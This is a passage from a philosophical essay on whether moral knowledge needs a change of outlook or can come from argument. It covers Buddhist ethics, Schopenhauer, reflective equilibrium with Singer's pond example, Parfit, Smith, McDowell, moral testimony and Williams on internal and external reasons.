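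Garfield's claim about receptivity does not depend on so high a standard. If attachment prevents people from taking the argument seriously, some of them must change before it can persuade them. Many people probably resist conclusions that threaten their self-importance. But Parfit is a counterexample to any claim that everyone must change first. He wrote that he had once felt imprisoned in himself, as if he were moving through a glass tunnel, and that the walls disappeared when his arguments changed his view of persons. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. He also admitted that the view was hard to keep believing and that some of his fears remained, as followers of the tradition would expect of someone who has reflected but not meditated.

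Practice may not be enough either. In *Buddhist Ethics*, a review of Garfield's book of that title, Richard Hayes (2022) discusses Shinran (1173–1263), a Japanese Buddhist who spent much of his life on practices like Śāntideva's and found himself no less deluded or egocentric. Shinran concluded that wanting to overcome the ego is itself egocentric, and that people can only accept liberation through something like grace from Amitābha Buddha. His failure is evidence that the practices don't always work. But his explanation seems too strong, since people can start something for selfish reasons and later lose interest in what they get out of it. A man may take up hospital visiting to impress his neighbours and keep going because the patients are lonely.

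### What kind of ethics is this?

Many interpreters reject Garfield's reading. Jake Davis's *Introduction* to a collection on Buddhist ethics (2017) describes the main alternatives. Damien Keown compared Buddhist ethics with Aristotle's, in which the virtues are central to a flourishing life, although he now thinks Buddhist thought lacks theories of the Western kind. Mark Siderits and Charles Goodman read Buddhist ethics as a form of consequentialism, which judges actions by how much good they bring about. Christopher Gowans suggests that Indian Buddhists mostly considered moral theory unimportant for their practical goals.

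If the consequentialists are right, the change of outlook is mainly a means to reducing suffering. People can learn by argument that they should reduce it, and meditation makes them better at doing so. The verses on ownerless suffering fit this reading well, since Śāntideva says in them that we should relieve suffering just because it is suffering. Garfield objects that Śāntideva never weighs one being's suffering against another's happiness, and that the good of others is the object of *bodhicitta* but not what makes it valuable. Against the Aristotelian reading, he says that bodhisattvas cultivate themselves to benefit others and do not treat their own perfection as the final goal.

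Garfield says *bodhicitta* is valuable because it is the only rational way to engage with the world, which is close to a reasons-based view. Lele, in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics*, also emphasises that Śāntideva uses claims about reality as premises for conclusions about how to live. Garfield's version of those premises relies heavily on interdependence, but he concedes to the Buddhist scholar Stephen Jenkins that no classical Indian text or Tibetan commentary explicitly derives virtue from an awareness of our connections with others. He offers the idea as a reconstruction from materials in the texts.

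The link between no-self and altruism is disputed. Gordon Davis points out that some Buddhists understand no-self as advice about how to relate to one's own experience, for example by not taking it personally, not as a claim about what ultimately exists. Not all interpreters accept the realist claim either. In *Moral Realism and Anti-Realism Outside the West* (2013), Davis notes that recent philosophers who defend Śāntideva's school, Madhyamaka, have favoured anti-realism, and argues that this leaves them unable to explain why compassion should be universal. He thinks another school, Yogācāra, offers a better basis for moral realism. Buddhism as a whole is therefore not a clear instance of the transformation conception, though a realist reading of Śāntideva comes close.

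### Compassion as contact with reality

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), a German philosopher who admired Indian thought, believed the mistake was to think that people are ultimately separate. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) he argues that only actions done from compassion have moral worth. In compassion, another person's suffering moves me as directly as my own normally does. This puzzled Schopenhauer, because I am not inside the other person's skin. He looked for an explanation in Kant's view that space and time belong to human experience and not to things as they are in themselves. Schopenhauer reasoned that there can be many things only where there is space and time, so reality in itself is not divided into many beings. He concluded that compassionate people, who distinguish less sharply between themselves and others, are closer to the truth than egoists, even if they have never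 read any philosophy.

Schopenhauer thought argument could do very little to make people good. He held that compassion rests on an immediate recognition that nobody can pass on in words, and that a philosopher can explain compassion but cannot produce it. Yet he believed that character is inborn and, with rare exceptions, fixed. His view supports the claim that moral insight requires a certain outlook, but it gives most people little hope of acquiring that outlook.

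Schopenhauer's metaphysics is hard to accept. Even if Kant was right about space and time, it does not follow that you and I are one being, because we may know nothing about how many things in themselves there are. Schopenhauer's description of compassion raises another problem. He criticised the Italian writer Ubaldo Cassina for thinking that compassionate people imagine the pain to be their own, and insisted that they remain aware throughout that the other person is the one suffering. That seems true of someone sitting beside a hospital bed. But if compassion involves a clear awareness of two people, it is hard to see how it could reveal that they are really one.

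The American philosopher Colin Marshall keeps the idea that compassion is a kind of insight but drops the claim that all people are one. In *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) he argues that a person can know many facts about a thing without being *in touch* with it. Being in touch with a property, in his sense, requires an experience that reveals the property as it is in itself. Someone who sees that a table is square is in touch with its shape, but someone who has only read its measurements is not.

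Marshall applies this to pain. A doctor may know where a patient's pain is, what causes it and how strong it is, and feel nothing. Pain is unpleasant and makes the person who has it want it to stop. An experience that reveals pain as it is must therefore also be unpleasant and include some desire for the pain to end. Marshall identifies this experience with compassion. The indifferent doctor need not believe anything false, but he is out of touch with something real, and learning more facts will not change that.

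Marshall's idea of contact offers an answer to the problem of Julius King, Murdoch's perceptive manipulator. Julius knows what other people feel, but if their misery only amuses him, his experience of it is nothing like the misery itself. Marshall can therefore say that Julius lacks contact with their misery without saying that he lacks information about it. It is less certain that contact has to be compassionate. Some people find another person's pain so distressing that they leave the room. They seem to be in touch with how bad the pain is, but they most want their own distress to stop.

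### From seeing suffering to relieving it

Even if self-centred people miss something real, it does not immediately follow that they ought to act differently. People are out of touch with many real things, such as what it is like to be a bat, and nobody blames them for it. Davis notes that writers on Buddhist ethics have sometimes worried about this step from seeing things as they are to claiming that we ought to reduce suffering.

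Garfield bridges the gap by assuming that people who see the world rightly will inevitably act well. He calls this a rather optimistic thesis about human psychology and admits that it could be wrong. Even if it is true that clear-sighted people *will* act this way, it doesn't follow that they ought to, just as it wouldn't follow that they ought to sleep if seeing clearly always made them sleepy.

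A better argument starts from what suffering is like. Robbiano and Sinha say that Buddhists do not separate what is from what ought to be, and this is most convincing for one's own pain. A person with a bad toothache can hardly doubt that there is some reason to stop it. If that reason comes from the pain and not from whose pain it is, then anyone who is properly aware of another person's toothache is also aware of a reason to help. A critic could say that this assumes from the outset that pain includes an "ought". But the assumption is no more suspicious here than in the sufferer's own case, where few people would object to it.

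A reasons-based philosopher can accept this step, since almost everyone has been in pain and can understand why it is bad. An argument is then enough to show that other people's pain is bad too. Compassion has a narrower role here than Schopenhauer gave it. It may make the conclusion vivid, and people who have never suffered in a certain way may need it to understand the premise.

Some self-centred people may also make no mistake about their own importance. A father who rescues his own daughter first need not think that she matters more than other children. An egoist can grant that his pain is no worse than anyone else's and say that he simply cares about it more. To show that the egoist is wrong, Śāntideva needs the moral principle that people should not favour themselves unless some difference between them and others justifies it. Neither the doctrine of no-self nor contact with other people's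 pain establishes that principle. Contact also leaves many practical questions open. A dentist who feels for a frightened patient may still have good reason to carry on drilling, and a nurse with two patients in pain has to decide whom to treat first.

According to canonical sources that Davis cites, even the Buddha was at first unsure after his awakening whether he owed it to others to teach what he had discovered. If awakening is seeing things as they are, doing so did not settle the question for him. In the traditional story, he thinks teaching would be wearisome because nobody would understand. The god Brahmā pleads with him, saying that some people have only a little dust in their eyes. The Buddha then looks at the world again out of compassion, sees that this is true, and decides to teach.

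## How much moral knowledge can argument give by itself?

Śāntideva's case against egoism depends on a moral principle about when people may favour themselves. Philosophers who hold a reasons-based view think people can find and test such principles by thinking about them. Many use *reflective equilibrium*, a method that the American philosopher John Rawls named and described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

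### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

A person who uses the method of reflective equilibrium begins with moral judgements they already hold, some about single cases and some more general. They set aside any that they made while frightened or upset, without knowing the facts, or with something to gain from the answer. Rawls called the rest considered judgements. Next they look for principles that fit and explain these judgements. The fit is rarely perfect, so they have to revise something. They may drop a principle that conflicts with a judgement they can't give up, or give up a judgement because the principle it conflicts with explains so much else. They reach equilibrium when their judgements and principles agree.

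Someone who only removes inconsistencies from their first opinions reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls preferred a wide one, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could consider all of these, so a wide equilibrium is an ideal that people can only approach. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, adds that the background theories need some support apart from the moral principles they are used to defend. If I accept a theory of free will only because it leads to my favourite principle of justice, it gives me no extra reason to accept the principle.

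Michael DePaul argues that the method can lead someone to reject most of their original beliefs and accept the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche. But a principle affects the result only if the person finds it convincing, which depends partly on their outlook. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint appeal in equality. If this person follows Rawls's suggestion to discard judgements in which we have little confidence, they will discard the judgements that might have led them to revise the others. This is a good reason to let hesitant judgements into the process.

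Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a more serious problem. A person could calmly and confidently judge that killing at random is morally required, and then build a coherent set of principles around that judgement. Defenders of the method compare this person to a scientist so committed to creationism that correct laboratory procedure cannot help them. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher who defends the method, says that someone can follow it conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles they reach. That seems right, but it means that coherence is not enough, and that at least some of the judgements people start with must already be worth trusting.

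### From the pond to Bengal

The philosopher Peter Singer criticises reflective equilibrium, but his essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality* is a good worked example of it. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees, and India could not feed them without help. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, while its share of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde had already passed £275 million.

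Suppose a reader starts with three judgements. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food are bad. The second is that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means muddying their clothes. The third is that people do nothing wrong when they buy new clothes they don't need instead of giving the money to famine relief.

The reader now looks for a principle. One candidate is that morality only forbids harming others. This fits the judgement about new clothes, but the study guide *Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* points out that it fails in the case of the pond, because someone who walks past has not harmed the child but has surely done wrong. Singer proposes instead that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. This explains why the passer-by must wade in. But if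 donations to relief funds save lives, it also implies that buying the clothes is wrong.

A reader could try to avoid Singer's conclusion by limiting his principle to people nearby, or to cases where nobody else can help. Singer grants that people may once have been better able to help their neighbours than strangers abroad, but says that relief workers can now direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively. He also argues that the passer-by has no less of a duty because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. If neither limit is defensible, the reader has to give up the judgement about clothes, and with it the usual line between duty and charity.

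Singer says he wants to alter "the whole way we look at moral issues". He says well-off people don't feel ashamed of buying clothes to look well dressed, because giving the money away does not occur to them. A reader he persuades may start to notice what else the money for a coat could have bought. Here an argument has changed the reader's outlook, whereas on the transformation conception the change of outlook has to come first.

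Readers cannot work out from logic alone which belief to revise. They could keep their view about clothes and reject the principle. Singer also assumes that death from hunger is bad, and says that those who disagree need read no further. So his argument extends what people already know and does not give moral knowledge to someone who has none. This is not much of a weakness, since nearly everyone accepts his starting points. A follower of Murdoch may say that the pond example persuades people because it makes them picture a particular child. That probably does help, but readers can still test the principle on cases where they picture nobody.

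Another passage in the essay illustrates what argument does well. Singer considers the argument that I need not give more than £5 to the refugees, because they would have enough if everyone in my position gave £5, and I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my position. This looks sound, and the conclusion is convenient for me. But Singer points out that the premise about everyone giving £5 is hypothetical. Since not everyone will give, it follows only that I would have no duty to give more if everyone else gave £5.

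Anyone can check this correction, even someone who dislikes Singer and would rather keep the money. They need not trust Singer's character or share his outlook, because every step is written out. M, by contrast, relies mainly on her own sense of fairness when she judges her second view of D to be better than her first. The correction also works against self-interest, which Murdoch thought was the main source of distortion. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) studied the method itself by simulating reflective equilibrium on a computer. They found that mutual adjustment can improve a set of commitments, although we cannot learn from a formal model whether anyone's moral commitments are true.

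Careful thinkers also make mistakes that they don't notice. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), cited in the encyclopedia entry, found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People who know this can vary the order and see whether their judgement changes. Researchers have also measured the effects of ethics teaching to study whether moral arguments change behaviour.

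Singer complains that many considered judgements are emotional responses that evolved in conditions that no longer exist. He thinks this is why people are more reluctant to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley towards someone. But concern for a child drowning close by may have evolved too, so a critic can make the same complaint about his pond example. Singer can reply that he presents the example as an application of his principle and not as the evidence for it, but then the principle has to be credible in its own right.

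### Reasons that people can see by thinking

Derek Parfit believed that some truths about reasons are credible in this way. Singer's *Does Anything Matter* (2011), a column about Parfit's book *On What Matters*, explains that we can see we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now, just as we can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. On this view, we also have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent other people's agony. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir 2016) gives Parfit's example of smoking. Smoking is likely to shorten a person's life, so they have a reason to avoid it even if they don't care about living long. Bernard Williams would deny this because he thought a person's reasons depend on their motivations.

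In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), Parfit writes that truths about reasons are of a distinctive kind, and that we should not expect to know them as we know the world around us. He thought that asking how people could detect such truths, which they cannot see or touch, rested on a mistaken comparison. Mathematics is similar in this respect, since mathematicians don't need to detect numbers.

In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) retells a story about a young Swiss guest of R. M. Hare's who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express somebody's concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit objects that Hare never tried to remind the guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter. In Parfit's view, the guest could have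 recognised this by thinking about suffering, without first becoming a better person.

Kantymir finds Parfit's reliance on self-evident truths problematic. If only one of two careful people finds a claim self-evident, Parfit should be able to say what the other has missed. In ethics we may only be able to repeat the claim, whereas in arithmetic we can usually point to a mistake. Parfit tried to reduce the problem by arguing that the best versions of several rival moral theories agree. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats *On What Matters* as an extended argument that moral progress is possible.

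The truths that seem most self-evident are also very general. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard considers a widow whose husband had led a secret life. A sweet lie may spare her even greater misery, but if she really wants the truth, it wrongs her. Everyone agrees that her misery is bad, but to decide what to tell her, a friend also has to judge how much she wants to know and how much that matters.

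### What would ideal reasoners want?

Michael Smith hoped to explain moral truth without appealing to special truths of Parfit's kind. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he proposed that something is desirable if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would know how to achieve their aims, and their desires would form a coherent whole. Smith claimed that they would all end up with the same desires, whatever they had wanted to begin with. It would not be enough if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, because their agreement would be an accident, and people who wanted something else would have a different morality.

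Smith thought that when an argument convinces coherent people that something is desirable, they come to desire it. He also expected their views to grow closer as the influence of religion declined and people became better at critical thinking. If he was right, argument could eventually change what people care about as well as what they believe.

Thirty years later, Smith calls this attempt to vindicate morality a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds what he considers good grounds for rejecting them, and brings his own views into equilibrium. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, Smith would have to know what is desirable. But he had defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners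 would all want, so he cannot use desirability to decide who the ideal reasoners are. In the book he had blamed group-think or intellectual arrogance when reasoners failed to converge. He now accepts that he could not identify either without assuming which moral conclusions were correct.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent, without any moral premises. Some kinds of thing have a standard built into them. A good parasite, for example, is one that feeds successfully on its host, and we can say so without approving of parasites. He thinks agents have a built-in standard too. An ideal agent does what they have most reason to do, and does it *robustly*, meaning they would also do it in a wide range of other circumstances.

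An agent's own weakness of will could prevent this, and so could other people or the agent's future self, if that self has conflicting desires. Smith concludes that ideal agents need self-control and two desires: that everyone have the abilities required to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and that they themselves not interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. An agent who lacks these desires can be criticized as an agent. All ideal agents therefore converge on helping and not interfering, but can otherwise want very different things. Smith now thinks he was wrong to require agreement about everything desirable.

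If Smith's argument works, people can derive moral reasons from the nature of agency, with no change of outlook. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, denies that anyone can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. One doubt about Smith's argument is that other people's restraint protects my plans, while my restraint mostly protects theirs, so a tyrant could want everyone else to be ideal but exempt himself. Smith would say that the tyrant's success is fragile because it depends on his staying in power. That gives the tyrant a reason to fear rivals, but it is less clear that it shows a defect in his desires.

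Smith says he has not yet shown that his account of ideal agents is the best one. He also says the reasons it supports are very vague. They leave open how much people should help and when help becomes interference. He suggests that societies could agree on rules, or that philosophers could return to reflective equilibrium, starting from these reasons. Either way, someone who accepts the whole argument still has to work out what the reasons require in a particular case.

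### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, focuses on the difficulty of particular cases. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person might see that a joke has embarrassed a new colleague and change the subject. They act because the situation calls for it, and may be able to say only that it was "the thing to do". They must also notice when sparing one person's feelings would violate another person's rights. McDowell infers that nobody can be fully kind without being fair, and that the virtues are all part of a single ability to recognise what situations require.

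On his account, virtuous people do not always weigh reasons on each side. When courage requires someone to stay, the requirement *silences* the danger as a reason for running away. In that situation the danger is no reason at all, rather than a weaker one, and a brave person sees it that way. Someone who is tempted to run but resists does the right thing without quite sharing the brave person's view of the situation.

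If principles could capture all this knowledge, an unkind person could learn them and reach the same verdicts as a kind one. McDowell thinks this is quite implausible. He says that however subtle a code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to someone who hasn't changed their mind. For example, the rule that one should visit friends in hospital needs an exception for a friend who hates being seen ill, and then an exception to that exception for a friend who says he hates it but is terribly lonely.

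McDowell uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein against the common view that a judgement is rational only if it follows a rule someone could state, since otherwise nothing would make today's verdict consistent with yesterday's. Suppose a pupil told to "Add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote and said up to 1000 is compatible with this, even his statement that he was adding 2 each time, because he may have understood those words in his own way too. His correct answers up to 1000 therefore don't prove that he had grasped the rule and was being guided by it mechanically, as we are inclined to say.

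McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002 after 1000. This confidence depends on people sharing a sense of what is similar to what, along with many other interests and feelings, and not on our having found a mechanism that guarantees the result. He takes this idea from Stanley Cavell, who calls the shared background "the whirl of organism". So even in arithmetic, following a rule depends on shared responses that the rule does not guarantee. If this doesn't make arithmetic irrational, a similar dependence doesn't make moral judgement irrational. Someone who has run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" may still be right.

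McDowell makes a similar point about learning. Children see a few examples of kindness, hear some talk about them, and go on to handle new cases. He thinks the examples make them more sensitive to certain similarities. It would be even more surprising if they had guessed a complete formula that no adult can state.

This defends uncodifiable knowledge against the charge of irrationality, but it does not show that moral knowledge is uncodifiable. Arithmetic has good rules despite Wittgenstein's argument, and McDowell himself says that it has no hard cases of the moral kind. He thinks ethics is different because exceptions to moral principles keep turning up. This matches most people's experience, but a defender of principles may hope to find better ones.

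McDowell also gives argument a large role. A skilful description, or a reminder of what a concept is for, can bring someone to see a case differently. He counts these methods as appeals to reason, though they do not compel agreement as a proof does. They go beyond argument if argument means reasoning from premises the listener already accepts, because the listener may have to see the case differently before accepting the premise.

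### Reasons without principles

Many defenders of principles can agree that no code settles every case. W. D. Ross listed basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and held that we must use judgement to decide which is most important when they conflict. Hard cases do not refute a list like this. Someone who knows that having made a promise is a reason to keep it knows something about morality, even if they can't tell whether to break a promise to one friend in order to comfort another.

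In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith draw the opposite conclusion from the way people learn. They argue that if people can learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones, the examples must share some pattern, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn. They conclude that someone could in principle state this pattern.

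McDowell can reply that people may need a moral outlook to recognise the pattern. He adds in a note that any general formula will contain words that produce hard cases. For example, people need some sense of what is humiliating to apply the principle "Never humiliate anyone". Moral knowledge is codifiable only if someone without the outlook could apply the principles correctly, and principles that use words like "humiliate" don't meet this condition. Jackson and his colleagues give grounds for believing that a pattern exists, but they don't provide a rule that an insensitive person could use.

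The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects even principles like Ross's but still thinks of morality in terms of reasons, a view called particularism. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a fact that is a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons vary in the same way. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but not if I discover you stole it from the library.

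Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can allow for this variation. A principle might tell people to return what they borrow unless the lender had no right to it. Dancy would doubt that anyone could complete the list of conditions. Examples probably can't settle the matter, because a defender of principles can amend the principle for each new exception and the particularist can then look for another.

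If Dancy is right, people can give reasons for moral judgements that cannot be codified. A person can explain why they kept the book from its lender, and others can object that the explanation leaves out something important. Dancy compares moral justification to telling a story in which the important features appear in the right order. Reflective equilibrium can also work without principles, since people can bring their judgements about different cases into agreement with one another. But a philosopher who relies on reasons does have to give up the idea that logic and neutral facts are enough to make someone a competent moral thinker. For example, a listener who has no idea why embarrassment is unpleasant will not follow the story about the new colleague.

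### Being told

People learn most of what they know about geography and medicine from others. Can they learn moral truths the same way? The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the example of someone who knows a formula in physics but has no idea why it contains one constant rather than another.

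For Hills, moral understanding is the ability to follow and give explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. Eleanor, who has only her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, could not work out whether it is also wrong to eat fish or wear leather. Hills thinks that a virtuous person needs these abilities to be "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Washington University in St. Louis). She concludes that people should generally not rely on moral testimony. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored it. This seems right, since Eleanor can stop eating meat today and ask her friend for the reasons tomorrow.

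Hills's view gives little support to the transformation conception, because Eleanor mostly lacks an explanation, which an argument could give her. But explanations may not be enough. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A man who was bullied at school may recognise bullying in an office sooner than a colleague who can define it perfectly. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, argues that moral knowledge includes skill in using moral concepts, and that testimony cannot pass on this skill even when the speaker gives the grounds.

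In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Sarah McGrath defends the hypothesis that people can gain and lose moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain and lose ordinary empirical knowledge. On this view, people can gain it through testimony and observation. Many children learn from their parents that it is wrong to mock someone's stammer, and it would be odd to say they don't know this until they can defend it. Moral knowledge would also be easy to lose. Someone might come to doubt that flogging is wrong if everyone they trusted began to defend it.

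Even if moral knowledge spreads like this, letting someone else decide what we think about abortion seems strange in a way that asking a stranger the way to the station does not. One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record we already need to know some of the right moral answers.

Makin has another explanation. When someone makes an empirical claim, we ask how they know, but when someone makes a moral claim, we ask why it is true. Paw prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not the reason it is there. If I say that it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story because it would hurt her feelings, the hurt is what makes telling it wrong. A person who only takes my word that telling it is wrong has missed the reason. But they might still know that it is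 wrong, just as a driver can know from a sign that a bridge is unsafe without knowing what is wrong with it.

Suppose a fair-minded friend had told M that D was spontaneous and not rude. If McGrath is right, M could have known this before she saw it for herself. But she would probably still have winced the next time D interrupted her, and she might have had to ask her friend whether the interruption was spontaneous or rude.

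## Can people have reasons that no reasoning would bring them to accept?

Eleanor takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, and presumably she cares about doing what is right. Suppose she didn't care, and no amount of thinking would change this. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought she would then have no reason to stop eating meat. John McDowell thought people can have reasons they would recognise only if they had been brought up differently or had undergone a conversion.

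Williams first defended his view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He distinguishes two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if doing it would serve some motive the person has. On the external interpretation, it can be true even if they have no such motive. Williams argues that external statements are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He later restated his thesis as the claim that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead them from their present motivations to the action.

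### What counts as motivation and deliberation

Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. If the man mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain his action, and he acts rationally given that belief. Still, Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol. He therefore holds that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the action would not satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If a woman longs to see her brother and he is on the next train, she has a reason to go to the station, even if she thinks he is abroad.

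Williams calls everything that can move a person their "subjective motivational set". It includes desires, loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. None of these has to be selfish.

He also defines deliberation broadly. People deliberate when they look for the most convenient way to get what they want, but also when they work out how to fit two aims into one afternoon, or which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would make it entertaining. Deliberation can also change what people want. A man who is eager to move to the country may lose interest after imagining February there in detail. Imagination can also create new desires, and other people can help with this.

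So an internal reason need not be obvious to the person who has it. If a sick man insists that he doesn't care about his health, his friends will still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams thinks they may well assume that at some level he wants to get better. If he really doesn't, his indifference doesn't rest on a false belief, and deliberation couldn't change it, then on Williams's view he has no reason to take the medicine. But Williams stresses that these are large assumptions, and that people could rarely know they were true.

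Williams takes his example of an external claim from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family know this and still insist that he has a reason to join, so they must mean that he has one whatever his motivations are. The example suits Williams, since most readers will side with Owen and suspect that the family's claim is false.

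### The argument against external reasons

Williams does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, they could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what they do intentionally.
3. An external reason would exist whether or not it motivated the person, so its existence alone cannot explain what they do.
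4. It could therefore explain their action only if they came to believe in it and acquired a new motivation by doing so.
5. They would have to come to believe in it by considering the matter correctly, which means by deliberating correctly.
6. Deliberation starts from the motivations a person already has.
7. If correct deliberation could lead from those motivations to the new one, the person had an internal reason all along.
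8. So there are no external reasons.

The fifth premise rules out some ways in which Owen might change his mind. His family's speeches might be so stirring that he comes to believe family honour is a reason to enlist, and enlists. But the speeches could have had this effect even if honour were no reason at all. Someone who believes in external reasons wants Owen to accept the claim because he has thought about it properly. Williams then sees no way for the new motivation to meet two demands at once. Owen must be able to reach it rationally from his old motivations, yet it must not be connected with them in any of the ways that deliberation connects motivations.

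One reply is that rational people have a general disposition to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. If Owen has this disposition, believing that he has a reason to join the army will be enough to move him, even if he has no special interest in it. Williams objects that this explains how the belief could move Owen, but not what would make the belief true.

Williams adds that people who insist on external reasons seem to want to accuse the other person of irrationality. He thinks this accusation is bluff once the speaker stops claiming that deliberation would change the person's mind. But he thinks we can still say that someone is inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, or that things would be much nicer if that person changed.

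### McDowell's reply

In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), McDowell praises Williams for his flexible account of what internal reasons can draw on. He also points out that, if Williams's argument is right, ethical considerations give reasons only to people whose motivations they connect with, or can be made to connect with.

McDowell accepts the first half of premise 5, that people who come to believe in an external reason must end up considering the matter correctly. He denies the second half, that they must get there by deliberating. Most people who care about others acquired that concern from the adults who praised, scolded and comforted them as they grew up, before they could argue about it. Someone who missed such an upbringing might need a conversion instead. In the central passage, which Moezzi quotes in *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*, McDowell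 describes conversion as an intelligible change in what moves a person, which they do not reach by practical reasoning from the motivations they already had. If the change leaves them considering matters correctly, he asks, why not say that they have become aware of reasons they had all along?

Moezzi objects that a convert merely acquires a new motivation and, with it, a new internal reason. The convert does acquire both, but McDowell can accept this, because he claims that the convert also had the reason beforehand, when nothing in them responded to it. The objection does show that conversion alone can't prove the earlier reason existed, since the same change could have happened without it. McDowell has removed an obstacle to believing in external reasons, but he still has to show that there are some.

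Murdoch's story of M does not help him here. M already had a sense of justice, loved her son and was capable of self-criticism. On Williams's view, these gave her an internal reason to look again at D, and perhaps to think better of her. Many changes of outlook probably draw on motives the person already has in this way. Williams says that rational thought, inspiration and conversion have no fixed boundaries between them. A man who attends the funeral of someone he bullied at school and comes away determined to treat people better may have drawn on a capacity for shame that he had never had occasion to use.

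McDowell therefore needs a conversion that draws on nothing of this kind. But the less a change depends on what the person was like before, the harder it is to see it as a discovery. A bang on the head could also make a selfish man generous. McDowell excludes such cases by requiring the change to be intelligible and to end in a correct view, but he then has to explain how anyone can tell which views are correct.

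In his published reply, Williams makes two points. One concerns what it is to deliberate correctly. McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks that only a virtuous person fully does so. Williams objects that what a virtuous person has reason to do may not suit someone who is not virtuous. For example, temperate people can safely go to a party with an open bar, but someone who knows that he can't stop after one drink has good reason to stay at home.

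Williams's other point is that McDowell's account turns a claim about one person's reasons into a general judgement about what people should do. When we tell Owen that he has a reason to enlist, we seem to be saying something about Owen in particular. On McDowell's account, Williams says, we are saying only that anyone who deliberated correctly would enlist in these circumstances. Williams accepts that his own account is "psychologistic", in that it treats a statement about someone's reasons as partly a statement about their psychology, and he thinks that it should be.

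A defender of McDowell can answer the first point by asking what a virtuous person would advise the drinker to do, instead of what the virtuous person would do. Good advice takes the drinker's weakness into account. This also partly answers the second point, since the advice now depends on what he is like. But it still doesn't depend on whether he could come to care about it, which Williams would say is the part that matters.

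### The cruel husband

Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly. This case makes Williams's view much harder to accept than Owen's case does. Suppose the man belittles her in front of their friends, frightens her when they are alone, and sees nothing wrong with it. Does he have a reason to stop?

Williams would first want to know what else the husband cares about. The husband may want his children to respect him, or remember with disgust how his father treated his mother. If seeing that he treats his wife the same way would move him to stop, he already has a reason to stop, even though he denies it. Most real husbands like him probably care about something of this sort, so Williams's view is less shocking in practice than it first sounds.

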